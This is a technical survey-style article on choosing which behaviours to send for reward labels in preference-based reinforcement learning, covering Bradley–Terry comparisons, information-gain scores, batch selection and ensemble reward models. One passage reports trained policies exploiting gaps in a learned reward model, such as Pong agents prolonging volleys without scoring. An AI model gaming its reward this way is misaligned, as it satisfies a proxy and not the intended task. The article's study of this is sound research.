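# Active learning for reward queries: ensembles, Gaussian processes and goal classifiers

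## Why a learner asks for only some reward labels

Active learning for reward queries is a family of reinforcement learning methods for choosing which of a system's behaviours a person or other judge should evaluate when evaluating them all is impractical. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action chosen by a rule called the policy, and receives a number called the reward that grades the step. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward along its trajectories.

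In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but some tasks have no built-in reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. In such cases the reward has to come from a labeller, which may be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a program such as a slow simulation.

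Training takes far more steps than a person could reasonably label. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) contrast about a million environment steps with 100 to 1,000 queries, each a request for one label. Both figures come from experiments by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) in *PEBBLE*, which presents an algorithm that learns from comparisons. The contractors who labelled for Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per query. At three seconds each, a million labels would take one person more than 800 hours, while a thousand would take about an hour.

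The few labels train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward the labeller would give, and this model then supplies the reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots in this way, with feedback on less than 1% of the interactions. The label budget, meaning the number of queries the experimenter can pay for, stays small, so the choice of queries may matter a good deal. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing algorithms with statistical guarantees require human feedback in every round, which is impractical, and selecting queries in a computationally feasible way remains an open challenge.

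### Ratings, comparisons and yes-or-no answers

In a rating query, the labeller gives a behaviour a number. *PEBBLE* (Lee et al.) notes that people have trouble doing this reliably. One labeller may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and the same labeller's scoring may drift over an afternoon.

In a comparison, the labeller sees two behaviours, usually as short clips, and picks the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. On simulated robots, a reward model trained on the total reward of each clip did much worse than one trained on comparisons, even when a program supplied the exact totals. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. People needed a while to understand very short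 clips, so the team looked for the shortest clips whose judging time grew in proportion to their length, and settled on one to two seconds.

A yes-or-no query asks only whether a behaviour or state counts as success. In Kong and Yang's example, a robot is learning a backflip, and the teacher labels a successful flip 1 and a failure 0. This is the least demanding question, but the answer leaves out a lot. Lee and colleagues object that a success classifier captures what the goal looks like but not how to reach it, whereas a comparison can show which of two failures is better.

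Most reward models in this field are ensembles (several models trained separately on the same task), Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions) or goal classifiers (models that estimate the probability that a state counts as success).

### From choices to rewards

A comparison yields a choice and no reward, so some assumption has to link the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the rewards over the steps of clip A. Then the probability that the labeller prefers A to B is

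$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If clip A has a total reward of 3 and clip B a total of 2, the labeller prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The probability rises to 0.95 if the difference is 3, and is one half if there is no difference. Chess's Elo system likewise estimates one player's chance of beating another from the gap between their ratings. Since only the difference matters, adding 10 to every clip's reward would not change the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore identify rewards only relative to one another, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labeller's actual answers as probable as possible.

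The formula implies that the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but a tired contractor can press the wrong button even on the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

### The query loop

Most of the methods repeat the same cycle:

1. The current policy acts in the environment. Clips from its trajectories, or pairs of clips, form the pool of unlabelled candidates.
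2. An acquisition function, a score for how useful an answer would be, ranks the candidates. Christiano and colleagues typically drew ten times as many pairs as they meant to show.
3. The labeller answers the highest-ranking queries.
4. The program updates the reward model on the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle starts again until the budget runs out.

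PEBBLE first explores without any reward, because clips of an untrained policy's erratic behaviour give a labeller little to judge. After each update of the reward model, it also recomputes the rewards of all stored experience, which would otherwise be out of date. The algorithm in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) starts from a given pool and a few labelled pairs, then makes a limited number of queries one at a time, updating after each answer. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the program waits until an episode ends and requests feedback on only the most uncertain state-action pairs.

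When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the beginning of training rather than throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what the model missed. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. Kong and Yang nevertheless prove guarantees for a scheme that explores first and makes all its queries afterwards. The two results are compatible because Kong and Yang's first phase deliberately gathers the information about the environment that any later task might need, while the early Pong clips came from a policy that had barely started to play.

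### Model uncertainty and label noise

Suppose a reward model for a walking robot compares two pairs of movements and gives each movement a 50% chance of being preferred. The first pair is two almost identical strides. The labeller has already compared strides like these a hundred times, and the answers split evenly. The second pair is a crawl and a hop, and the model has no labels relevant to either. Because the reasons for the two predictions differ, one answer about the crawl and the hop would teach the model more than another hundred about the strides, which would only confirm the split.

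The doubt about the crawl and the hop is model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which more labels would remove. The split over the strides is label noise, the variation in answers that remains however well the reward is known. A rule that selects any query with a prediction near 50% will use its limited labels on both kinds alike, and much of the research on acquisition functions aims to prevent this.

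Kong and Yang quantify label noise for yes-or-no queries by requiring the labeller's probability of answering "yes" to differ from one half by at least some margin on every query. An expert who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3. A labeller who guesses has a margin close to zero, and no choice of queries will make the result reliable.

### What choosing can save, and what eats into the saving

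A simple example shows why it helps to choose queries. Suppose a robot opens a drawer, and a labeller says "yes" if the drawer is open past some unknown threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner using bisection first asks about 0.5. If the answer is "yes", the threshold is lower and the learner next asks about 0.25; if "no", it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after seven noiseless labels the interval is 1/128 wide, or less than 1% of the scale.

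Random points do much worse. Once two labels bracket the threshold, the learner can already predict the label of any point outside the bracket. With $n$ random points the bracket is on average about $2/n$ wide, so narrowing it to an average of 1% takes about 200 labels. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives the general form, in which an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels or about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ well-chosen ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) expresses the same result as $\log_2(m)+1$ chosen labels being worth $m$ random ones, so about 21 chosen labels would replace a million random ones.

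Reward learning rarely achieves anything like this, partly because bisection assumes that the midpoint is available. Kong and Yang point out that in reinforcement learning, the system may not yet be able to reach the most informative states.

Noise does more damage, because a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the threshold. If a labeller is right 80% of the time, the chance that all seven bisection answers are right is $0.8^7$, about 21%. Asking each question 15 times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to about 97%, but uses 105 labels. Better schemes need fewer, and noise also affects random labelling, so choosing queries can still need fewer labels than random selection, but more than seven. The number needed depends heavily on how noisy the answers are near the threshold. The bounds in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision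 Boundary* (2017) grow only with powers of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the probability of a correct answer stays a fixed margin above one half right up to the threshold. When that probability approaches one half near the threshold, the bound grows with a power of $1/\varepsilon$; if the approach is linear, halving the error takes four times the labels. A Bradley–Terry labeller behaves in the second way, since its probability of preferring one option passes smoothly through one half as the two rewards become equal, so it is least reliable on the close comparisons that bisection selects.

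The advantage can disappear entirely once the data has two dimensions. Dasgupta places the data on a circle and lets a straight line separate "yes" from "no". Suppose the line cuts off a small arc of "no" that holds 1% of the data. The arc could be in any of 100 separate places, and each query rules out one of them, so any algorithm needs about 50 queries to have an even chance of finding it. If the line divides the circle more equally, a few random labels find one "yes" and one "no", and bisection then locates the boundaries between them. A reward that only 1% of states earn resembles the small-arc case until the learner finds its first success.

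A large reward model can have thousands of weights to learn. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features in the representation that a reward model would get from the language model LLaMA 7B. An answer with two options carries at most one bit, so learning even the signs of 4,096 unrelated weights takes at least 4,096 answers. Choosing queries well can lower that number only if the weights are related or most of them hardly matter.

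The model may also be wrong. Suppose the labeller also answers "no" when the robot yanks the drawer too far, so that success runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Bisection gets a "yes" at 0.5, moves down, finds the edge at 0.4 and never queries a point above 0.5. Random queries would soon have produced a "no" at a point such as 0.8, which contradicts the model. Kong and Yang exclude this case by assuming that their model can represent the true response function. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) drops this assumption. Its algorithm needs more queries than the best possible one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. Improving on that factor in general is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can do it.

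### Random selection and simulated labellers

For these reasons, the number of labels a method saves has to be measured in each setting, by comparing it with random selection, which picks queries uniformly from the pool. Random selection needs no computation or uncertainty estimate, and it gives a representative sample of the pool even when the reward model is wrong. A more complex method is justified only if it performs better.

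Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) ran an early test of this kind in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. For each query, an expert compared two short trajectories from the same starting state and indicated which was closer to the desired behaviour. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 selected ones. On Acrobot, where a two-link robot must swing up into a handstand, 25 random queries were enough, so selection could save very few. Selection also helped little on a bicycle-balancing task.

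Part of the tenfold reduction in queries may come from better candidate policies rather than from better choices among them. The random queries of Wilson and colleagues compared policies drawn without regard to earlier answers, while their selected queries compared policies that those answers had made plausible. An ablation in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) is a cleaner test because it changes only the selection rule.

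The expert in the 2012 experiments was a program, as it has been in most experiments since. A simulated labeller bases its answers on the true reward of a benchmark task, which the learner can't see. It replies at once, so researchers can repeat a run many times, and they can use the true reward to measure how good the final policy is. When the labellers are people, researchers can usually include only a few, and *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that chance then leads to false conclusions.

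People are not perfect judges. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated labellers with specific faults. One flips a tenth of its answers, another chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs of poor clips or call near-equal clips a tie. PEBBLE and an older method did fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly when some were wrong.

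It is harder to say how far real people fall short of a perfect program. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones on most robot tasks. On many Atari games, human labels worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. On one robot task people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright. Each human result came from a single run, so these figures are rough. People may also fail in ways that none of the *B-Pref* labellers imitates. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a person teaching a robot attends to some aspects of a task and neglects others. They aim their queries at the neglected aspects, and when queries were few, this beat a standard active method by up to 30.8% in simulation.

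## How a candidate query is scored

An acquisition function needs more than a single reward model, because one model's prediction of 50% could come from either label noise, as with the two strides, or model uncertainty, as with the crawl and the hop. The usual solution is to keep several reward models that all fit the labels so far. Their predictions will all be close to 50% for the strides but can differ widely for the crawl and the hop.

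Let $p_m$ be the probability that model $m$ of $M$ assigns to the labeller picking the first option of a comparison (or answering "yes" to a yes-or-no query), and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. Four common scores depend only on these probabilities.

Predictive entropy is $h(\bar p)$, where

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. It equals 1 bit when $\bar p$ is one half and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain.

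Vote disagreement counts each prediction $p_m$ as a vote for the first option if it is above one half and for the second if it is below. If a fraction $v$ of the votes are for the first option, the score is $v(1-v)$. This is the variance of the votes, and it peaks at 0.25 when they split evenly.

The variance of the predicted probabilities, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$, uses the unrounded values, so it also reflects how far apart the models' predictions are. "Disagreement" means this variance unless stated otherwise.

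Information gain is

$$I = h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m).$$

The first term is the total unpredictability of the answer. The second is the unpredictability that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right. This remainder is label noise, so subtracting it leaves the model uncertainty.

### Five models, four queries

The scores can rank the same queries very differently. Suppose five models, all equally credible, make these predictions:

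| Query | Predictions | Predictive entropy (bits) | Vote disagreement | Variance of probabilities | Average individual entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 five times | 1 | depends on ties | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 three times, 0.05 twice | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.194 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.55 three times, 0.45 twice | 0.9997 | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.9928 | 0.007 |
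| D | 0.95 five times | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy ranks A first and C just behind, although neither is worth labelling. In A, all five models give each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer would leave them exactly as credible as before. Vote disagreement gives B and C the same score, 0.24, because rounding turns 0.55 and 0.95 into the same vote. A's score depends on how the program breaks ties. If each model votes at random, the most likely result is a three-to-two split, which also scores 0.24.

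Before the labeller answers, the group of three models has a combined probability of 60%. By Bayes' rule, this rises to 97% if the labeller picks the first option in B and drops to 7% if they pick the second. In C, the same two answers move it to 65% or 55%. One label on B would therefore nearly settle which group is right, while C would need many labels to do the same.

Entropy measures both noise in the answers and the model's ignorance, so it becomes less useful for choosing queries as training goes on. As labels remove the ignorance, a growing share of the high-entropy queries will be close calls that further answers can't settle.

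Variance and information gain agree in this table, but they can part ways near 0 and 1. When the predictions lie close together, information gain is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{\text{variance of the predicted probabilities}}{2\ln 2\;\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

which is the disagreement between the models divided by a multiple of the variance of the answer itself. Suppose two models predict 0.5 and 0.7 for one query, and 0.8 and 0.99 for another. The variances are almost equal, at 0.010 and 0.009, but the information gains are 0.03 and 0.08 bits. In the second query, the less likely answer would be 20 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so it could nearly rule the second model out.

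### Where information gain comes from

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 to value an experiment by the information it is expected to yield. In a Bayesian treatment, the reward model's parameters $\theta$ are unknown, and a probability distribution called the posterior describes what the labels so far imply about them. The value of a query is then the expected drop in the entropy of that posterior:

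$$H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_y\left[H(\theta\mid y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the labeller's answer. This is hard to compute directly. A program would have to update the posterior once for every possible answer to every candidate, which for a pool of 150,000 comparisons means 300,000 updates to choose one query. It would then have to measure the entropy of a distribution over perhaps thousands of parameters.

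Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by using a symmetry. The information the answer carries about the parameters equals the information the parameters carry about the answer, so the score can be written as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual parameter settings. These are entropies of a single yes-or-no answer, so they are easy to calculate, and the same posterior can be used to score every query in the pool. They named the score Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it is highest where individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions.

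Some estimation is still necessary, as *BALD and BED* (2022) explains, because the averages run over every possible setting of the parameters. The standard solution is to draw $M$ reward models from the posterior and compute

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{y}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)},$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to answer $y$, and $\bar p(y)$ is the average over the models. This is the earlier formula for $I$ in another form, and it approaches the true information gain as $M$ grows. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, used 1,000 samples. Their reward was a weighted sum of a few features of a trajectory, such as speed and distance to other cars, so a sample was just a short list of weights.

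Sampling a large neural network takes much more computation, so researchers often use only five separately trained networks. When their predictions are close together, an estimate of the information gain from five samples is about a fifth too low on average. This lowers most scores similarly, so it has little effect on the ranking. Random error is a bigger problem, because the program picks the highest of a very large number of rough estimates, and some candidates will rank highest by luck.

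### Does the better score save labels?

Houlsby's team compared BALD with eight alternatives, including random selection, entropy and voting committees of 2 or 100 models. They used three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets and three preference datasets. BALD clearly beat random selection in both classification and preference learning. On average, every alternative needed more labels than BALD to come within 2.5% of the accuracy achieved by training on the entire pool.

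BALD's advantage over entropy depended on the noise in the labels. One artificial dataset had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the two classes, and both entropy and voting did badly on it. On many of the real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign of little noise in those datasets. Without noise, each model is certain of its own prediction, so the second term of the information gain is zero and the two scores are identical. Human comparisons are rarely free of noise, so reward learning should be closer to the artificial case. BALD was also occasionally weak over the first few labels, when the model had too little data to be uncertain in the right places. The researchers suggest choosing those first points at random.

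A much more recent comparison used neural reward models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested information gain, the variance of the predicted choices and entropy on 12 simulated tasks, among them walking robots, mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen. A program answered 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. Each reward model was scored by how much probability it gave to the answers in 3,000 other comparisons. Information gain did best overall, followed by variance and then entropy. The two most accurate kinds of reward model did no better with variance or entropy than with random selection.

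Even information gain did not help every kind of reward model. In the paper's significance tests, it beat random selection for three of the five kinds, with the largest gain for an ensemble of five networks. It made no significant difference for networks that switch off random units to imitate an ensemble ($p = 0.825$). The paper's own method tracks a probability distribution over 200 numbers that determine the network's weights, and its gain could be due to chance ($p = 0.077$). Judging by the average scores, this method also did better with random queries than the ensemble did with selected ones, so on these tasks the type of reward model mattered more than the choice of queries.

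Another limitation is in the definition of information gain, which counts every bit about the parameters equally, even bits that will never affect a prediction anyone needs. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) point out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will face, so it tends to select data of little relevance. A robot could use up its query budget learning how to rate movements that no sensible policy would make. Their alternative measures the information a label gives about predictions instead of parameters. Some reward-learning methods go further and score a query by its effect on the policy's return.

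### Searching a pool or synthesising queries

Candidate queries can be drawn from a pool or synthesised. The computation needed to search a pool grows in proportion to its size, and the chosen query can be no better than the best pair in the pool. To synthesise a query, an optimiser adjusts the starting state and both sequences of actions until the score stops rising, which can produce behaviours that no pool contains. However, two 20-step clips of an arm with seven controls have 280 action values to adjust, and the program needs a model of how the robot responds to each of them.

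Biyik and colleagues encountered both problems. On a simulated Fetch robot, which reaches for an object, synthesising queries took too long. On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, and Tosser, where a robot throws an object into a basket, the optimiser failed to find good queries, and learning was worse than with queries from a pool of random behaviour. The pool contained no skilled trajectories, but it didn't need them because, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, comparing two bad landings can reveal the weights as well as comparing two good ones, provided that the pairs differ in enough ways.

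Synthesised queries may also mean little to a person. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) acknowledge this objection in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, as well as the concern that a model trained on synthesised pairs may not generalise to natural ones. In response to the first objection, they point out that other researchers have generated informative artificial examples for text classification.

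### What choosing comparisons can provably achieve

Their paper examines what an active learner, which can construct any pair of options, gains over a passive learner, which gets random pairs from some fixed distribution. The reward, which they call a utility, is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists $m$ known features of an option $x$, each between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ are unknown, but they are nonnegative and sum to 1.

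The passive learner does well if it only has to predict the answers to further pairs from the same distribution and the labeller makes no mistakes. The number of labels it needs for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ grows as $m/\varepsilon$. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has recovered the weights. Suppose that in every pair of driving clips, one car is both faster and safer than the other. Any labeller who values both speed and safety will pick that car, so the learner can predict every answer correctly without learning how much speed is worth how much safety, however many pairs are labelled. A policy trained on this reward model may soon have to make that trade-off.

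The active learner can construct the missing pair, in which one car is faster and the other safer. Ge and colleagues apply the bisection from the drawer example to each weight in turn. Each query is a pair that would tie if the weight were in the middle of its remaining range, so the answer removes about half of the range. Without noise, the number of queries grows as $m\log(\sqrt m/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance between the estimated and the true weights. With 10 features and an error of 0.01, this is about 70 comparisons.

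Noisy answers remove most of that speed because the algorithm has to repeat each query and follow the majority. The bound is proportional to $1/(p_0-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p_0$ is the chance of a correct answer when the rewards of the two options differ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. For a Bradley–Terry labeller, $p_0-\tfrac12$ is about a quarter of that difference, so the number of queries grows at least as fast as $m/\varepsilon^2$.

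The same noise can also help the passive learner. How often a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers one clip depends on the size of the reward difference, so the learner can estimate that size from the frequencies, whereas a perfectly consistent labeller would show only which clip is better. An earlier result, which the paper extends to other kinds of noise, shows that random pairs also recover the weights with a number of labels that grows as $m/\varepsilon^2$, provided the labeller follows the formula and the pairs differ in every combination of features. As the error shrinks, the two bounds then grow at the same rate. The proven advantage of choosing queries is greatest when random pairs are lopsided, like the driving clips, or when we cannot trust the Bradley–Terry formula enough to infer reward differences from the frequencies.

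### Choosing several queries at once

So far, the program has chosen each query after receiving the answer to the one before. The labeller has to wait while it updates the model and scores a large pool, and according to Biyik's team, participants in an earlier robotics study complained about how slow this was. A batch of, say, ten queries needs only one round of computation, and several people can answer the queries in parallel, but the program has to choose the tenth query without knowing the answers to the first nine.

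Taking the ten highest-scoring queries is a poor way to form a batch. Information gain changes smoothly with the features of a pair, so the closest neighbours of the best query score almost as high as the query itself, and the batch fills up with near-duplicates. A repeated query adds little: asking query B in the table once yields 0.69 bits, but asking it again adds only 0.16 bits, because the first answer already indicates which group of models is probably right.

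The ideal batch maximises the joint information gain, meaning the information from all the answers taken together. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, since there are more than $10^{16}$ ways to pick 10 queries from a shortlist of 200. BatchBALD, a popular method for classification, uses the joint information gain, but *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD can fail to distinguish model uncertainty from label noise. The paper proposes a score that uses the predicted probabilities instead, which performed better, took less time to evaluate and allowed larger batches.

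Biyik, Anari and Sadigh take a different shortcut by shortlisting the 200 pairs with the highest individual information gain and then picking a varied set of ten. Two pairs count as similar if the difference in features between the trajectories is nearly the same in both pairs. One of their methods sorts the shortlist into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each. A variant clusters only the pairs on the outer edge of the shortlist, which spreads the batch out further. Another method, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with the lower information gain until ten are left.

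Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that gives more weight to varied ones. In its simplest form, the weight of a set of two queries is

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S^2),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their information gains and $S$ is their similarity, which is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the batch already contains a query worth 0.69 bits. Adding another worth 0.69 with a similarity of 0.99 gives a much smaller weight than adding one worth only 0.4 with a similarity of 0.1. The difference is a factor of about 17. For larger sets, a determinant plays the same role. Finding the set with the largest weight is NP-hard, so the program builds the batch greedily and at each step adds the query that increases the weight most.

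*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a free Python library that implements all of these methods. The library works with any simulation that follows the standard Gym interface, and it searches a fixed set of trajectories. Besides information gain, it offers volume removal, which favours queries whose possible answers are equally likely, and two scores meant for finding the best behaviour rather than the whole reward function. Unlike the variance above, its "disagreement" score is based on finding two plausible but conflicting sets of weights, and the labeller is shown the best trajectory under each.

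### What batches cost and save

To compare the batch methods, Biyik's team generated 100 random reward functions for each of five simulated tasks. Each method chose batches of ten from a pool of 500,000 pairs, for a total of 60 queries, or 90 on Lunar Lander. A program answered the queries without errors, and the researchers measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction. The determinantal method was significantly better than all the others on four of the tasks, and successive elimination did best on Lunar Lander. Overall, a time-limited search for the best joint information gain came third, and taking the ten highest-scoring pairs came last. The experiment doesn't show how the methods would rank with people, who make mistakes.

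Batch methods were much faster than synthesising queries one at a time. Synthesising single queries took an average of 36 seconds per query on a driving task, 46 on Tosser, 69 on Lunar Lander and 146 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Every batch method took about 3 seconds per query. For 60 queries on Swimmer, batching cuts computing time from almost two and a half hours to about three minutes. The labeller waits half a minute for each batch of ten queries and can then answer them without a pause.

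Batching does not explain all of the speedup, because the slow method synthesised its queries while the fast ones searched a pool. The top-ten method does little more than score the pool, yet it was hardly faster than the other batch methods, so scoring and sampling must take nearly all of the 30 seconds per batch. Searching the pool again for every query would therefore take roughly 30 seconds per query. On the driving task, that is almost as slow as synthesis, so almost all the saving comes from batching. On Swimmer, searching a pool cuts the time per query from 146 seconds to about 30, and batching cuts it further to 3.

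Random selection did poorly in these tests because many of its queries were redundant. Over the first four minutes of computing, the determinantal method learned clearly faster than both random selection and one-at-a-time synthesis. Four minutes is enough for about 80 queries in batches, but for only one synthesised query on Swimmer. If labels are so hard to obtain that computing time hardly matters, it is more relevant to compare methods at an equal number of queries, and smaller batches should do better in that comparison. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches, when each answer changes the model most, and enlarging them later.

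They also tested the batch method on ten people, who each answered 150 queries on the driving task and 150 on Tosser. Successive elimination selected the batches, with volume removal as the score. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable throws. The learned weights also reflected differences between people, such as which basket they preferred and whether they would rather hit another car than leave the road. No group answered random queries, so the study shows that the method works with human answers but not how many labels it saved.

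## Ensembles of preference models

Computing each score in the previous section requires several reward models that fit the labels so far. The exact posterior over the weights of a neural network is infeasible to compute, so most researchers train several networks on the same task and treat each one as if it were a sample from the posterior.

The members usually share an architecture but start from different random weights and see the labels in a different order. These differences matter little near the labelled clips, because training pulls every network towards the same answers. Elsewhere, few labels correct a network's output, so it depends largely on the starting weights. The members can therefore agree about the familiar strides and still differ over the hop. Clarke (2019) notes in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* that training an ensemble is not a Bayesian calculation,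 although its uncertainty estimates have been good in practice.

Small ensembles give coarse estimates of uncertainty. If three networks voted independently and at random on an unfamiliar pair, they would all agree one time in four, and the pair would look familiar. Five networks would all agree one time in sixteen.

### The 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues brought ensembles to reward learning with deep networks. They typically used three, which they called predictors, and the method worked as follows:

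1. For each predictor, the program draws a training set from the labelled comparisons with replacement, until it is as large as the original set. This is known as bootstrapping. Some comparisons appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all, so with 700 labels each predictor learns from about 440 different ones. This adds to the differences between the predictors.
2. The program holds back a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, also about 37%, to test each predictor. It adjusts a penalty on large weights so that the error on these labels stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the error on the training labels.
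3. It rescales each predictor's output separately, then averages the three to get the reward that trains the policy. Without the rescaling, a predictor that happened to use larger numbers would dominate the average.
4. It samples many pairs of clips from the policy's latest behaviour, and each predictor estimates which clip the labeller will prefer. The pairs with the highest variance across the predictors go to the labeller.

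Later researchers have implemented the last step in two ways. Clarke used the spread of the predicted probabilities, while Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, counted votes. The difference matters in a small ensemble, because three votes can only be unanimous or split two to one, so their variance is either 0 or 0.22. If more than a tenth of the candidates split the vote, a program that keeps the top tenth picks among them arbitrarily.

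Christiano and colleagues collected labels faster early in training. On the simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the labels on behavior from an untrained policy, then asked for labels less and less often, and the rate had halved after two million steps. On Atari games, they collected 500 labels at the start. Selection can do little for these early queries because the predictors differ only in their random starting weights before the first labels arrive. The Atari predictors trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, because new labels would have had too little weight in a much larger set.

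With 700 labels generated by a program, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success. Atari games were harder for the method. About 3,300 program-generated labels were enough to match or approach training on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider, but in Breakout and Space Invaders the method always scored lower. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in reward, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

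### Did the selection help?

These results show that comparisons can train a policy, but not that choosing them by disagreement helped. To test this, Christiano and colleagues reran the method with parts removed. One version kept the three predictors but chose queries at random, so any difference from the full method comes from query selection. Another used a single predictor and random queries, so comparing it with the first version shows the effect of averaging several predictors. The robot tests used 700 labels generated by a program and averaged five runs, while the Atari tests used 5,500 and averaged three.

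Selecting queries by variance had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues call the variance "a crude approximation" and report that using it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to score each query by the expected value of its answer, but left that to future work. Clarke reports that selection by variance helped on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and did harm on the rest, while other later writers mention only that it failed to improve on random selection. Both accounts can be true, since gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others. With three to five runs per task, small differences in either direction could also be due to chance.

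In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, dropped the selection step in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained policies on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels and chose every clip uniformly at random. They wrote that they would ideally have selected clips by the reward model's uncertainty, but the ensemble estimates had not improved on uniform sampling and had slowed down the reward model's updates.

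Training the policy to imitate a few human demonstrations first also saved labels. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. On Q\*bert, demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than 6,800 labels without demonstrations. Demonstrations take the policy to parts of the game it would rarely reach by itself, so even randomly chosen clips are worth labelling.

A slower selection method was also unlikely to save money at the time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of labels would have saved about $18, less than the $25 added by doubling the computing. The savings would be much larger for labels from doctors or engineers.

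### Why disagreement can fail

In a master's thesis, Clarke tried to explain the mixed results of 2017 and listed seven possible causes, including poor uncertainty estimates, large batches and tasks that are too easy. The first tests used CartPole, in which a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright. With an ensemble of five networks, four acquisition functions did not differ significantly from one another, and information gain did not significantly improve on random selection. The results were so erratic that Clarke had to average 40 runs, and a reward model trained on more labels sometimes produced a worse policy.

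Clarke tested whether selecting queries by information gain had failed to help because the same networks kept training as labels arrived. Networks trained this way have been trained on the early labels far more often than the late ones, which might distort their disagreement. Retraining them from scratch after every five labels improved the policies, but by a similar amount for random selection and information gain, so continued training did not explain the failure.

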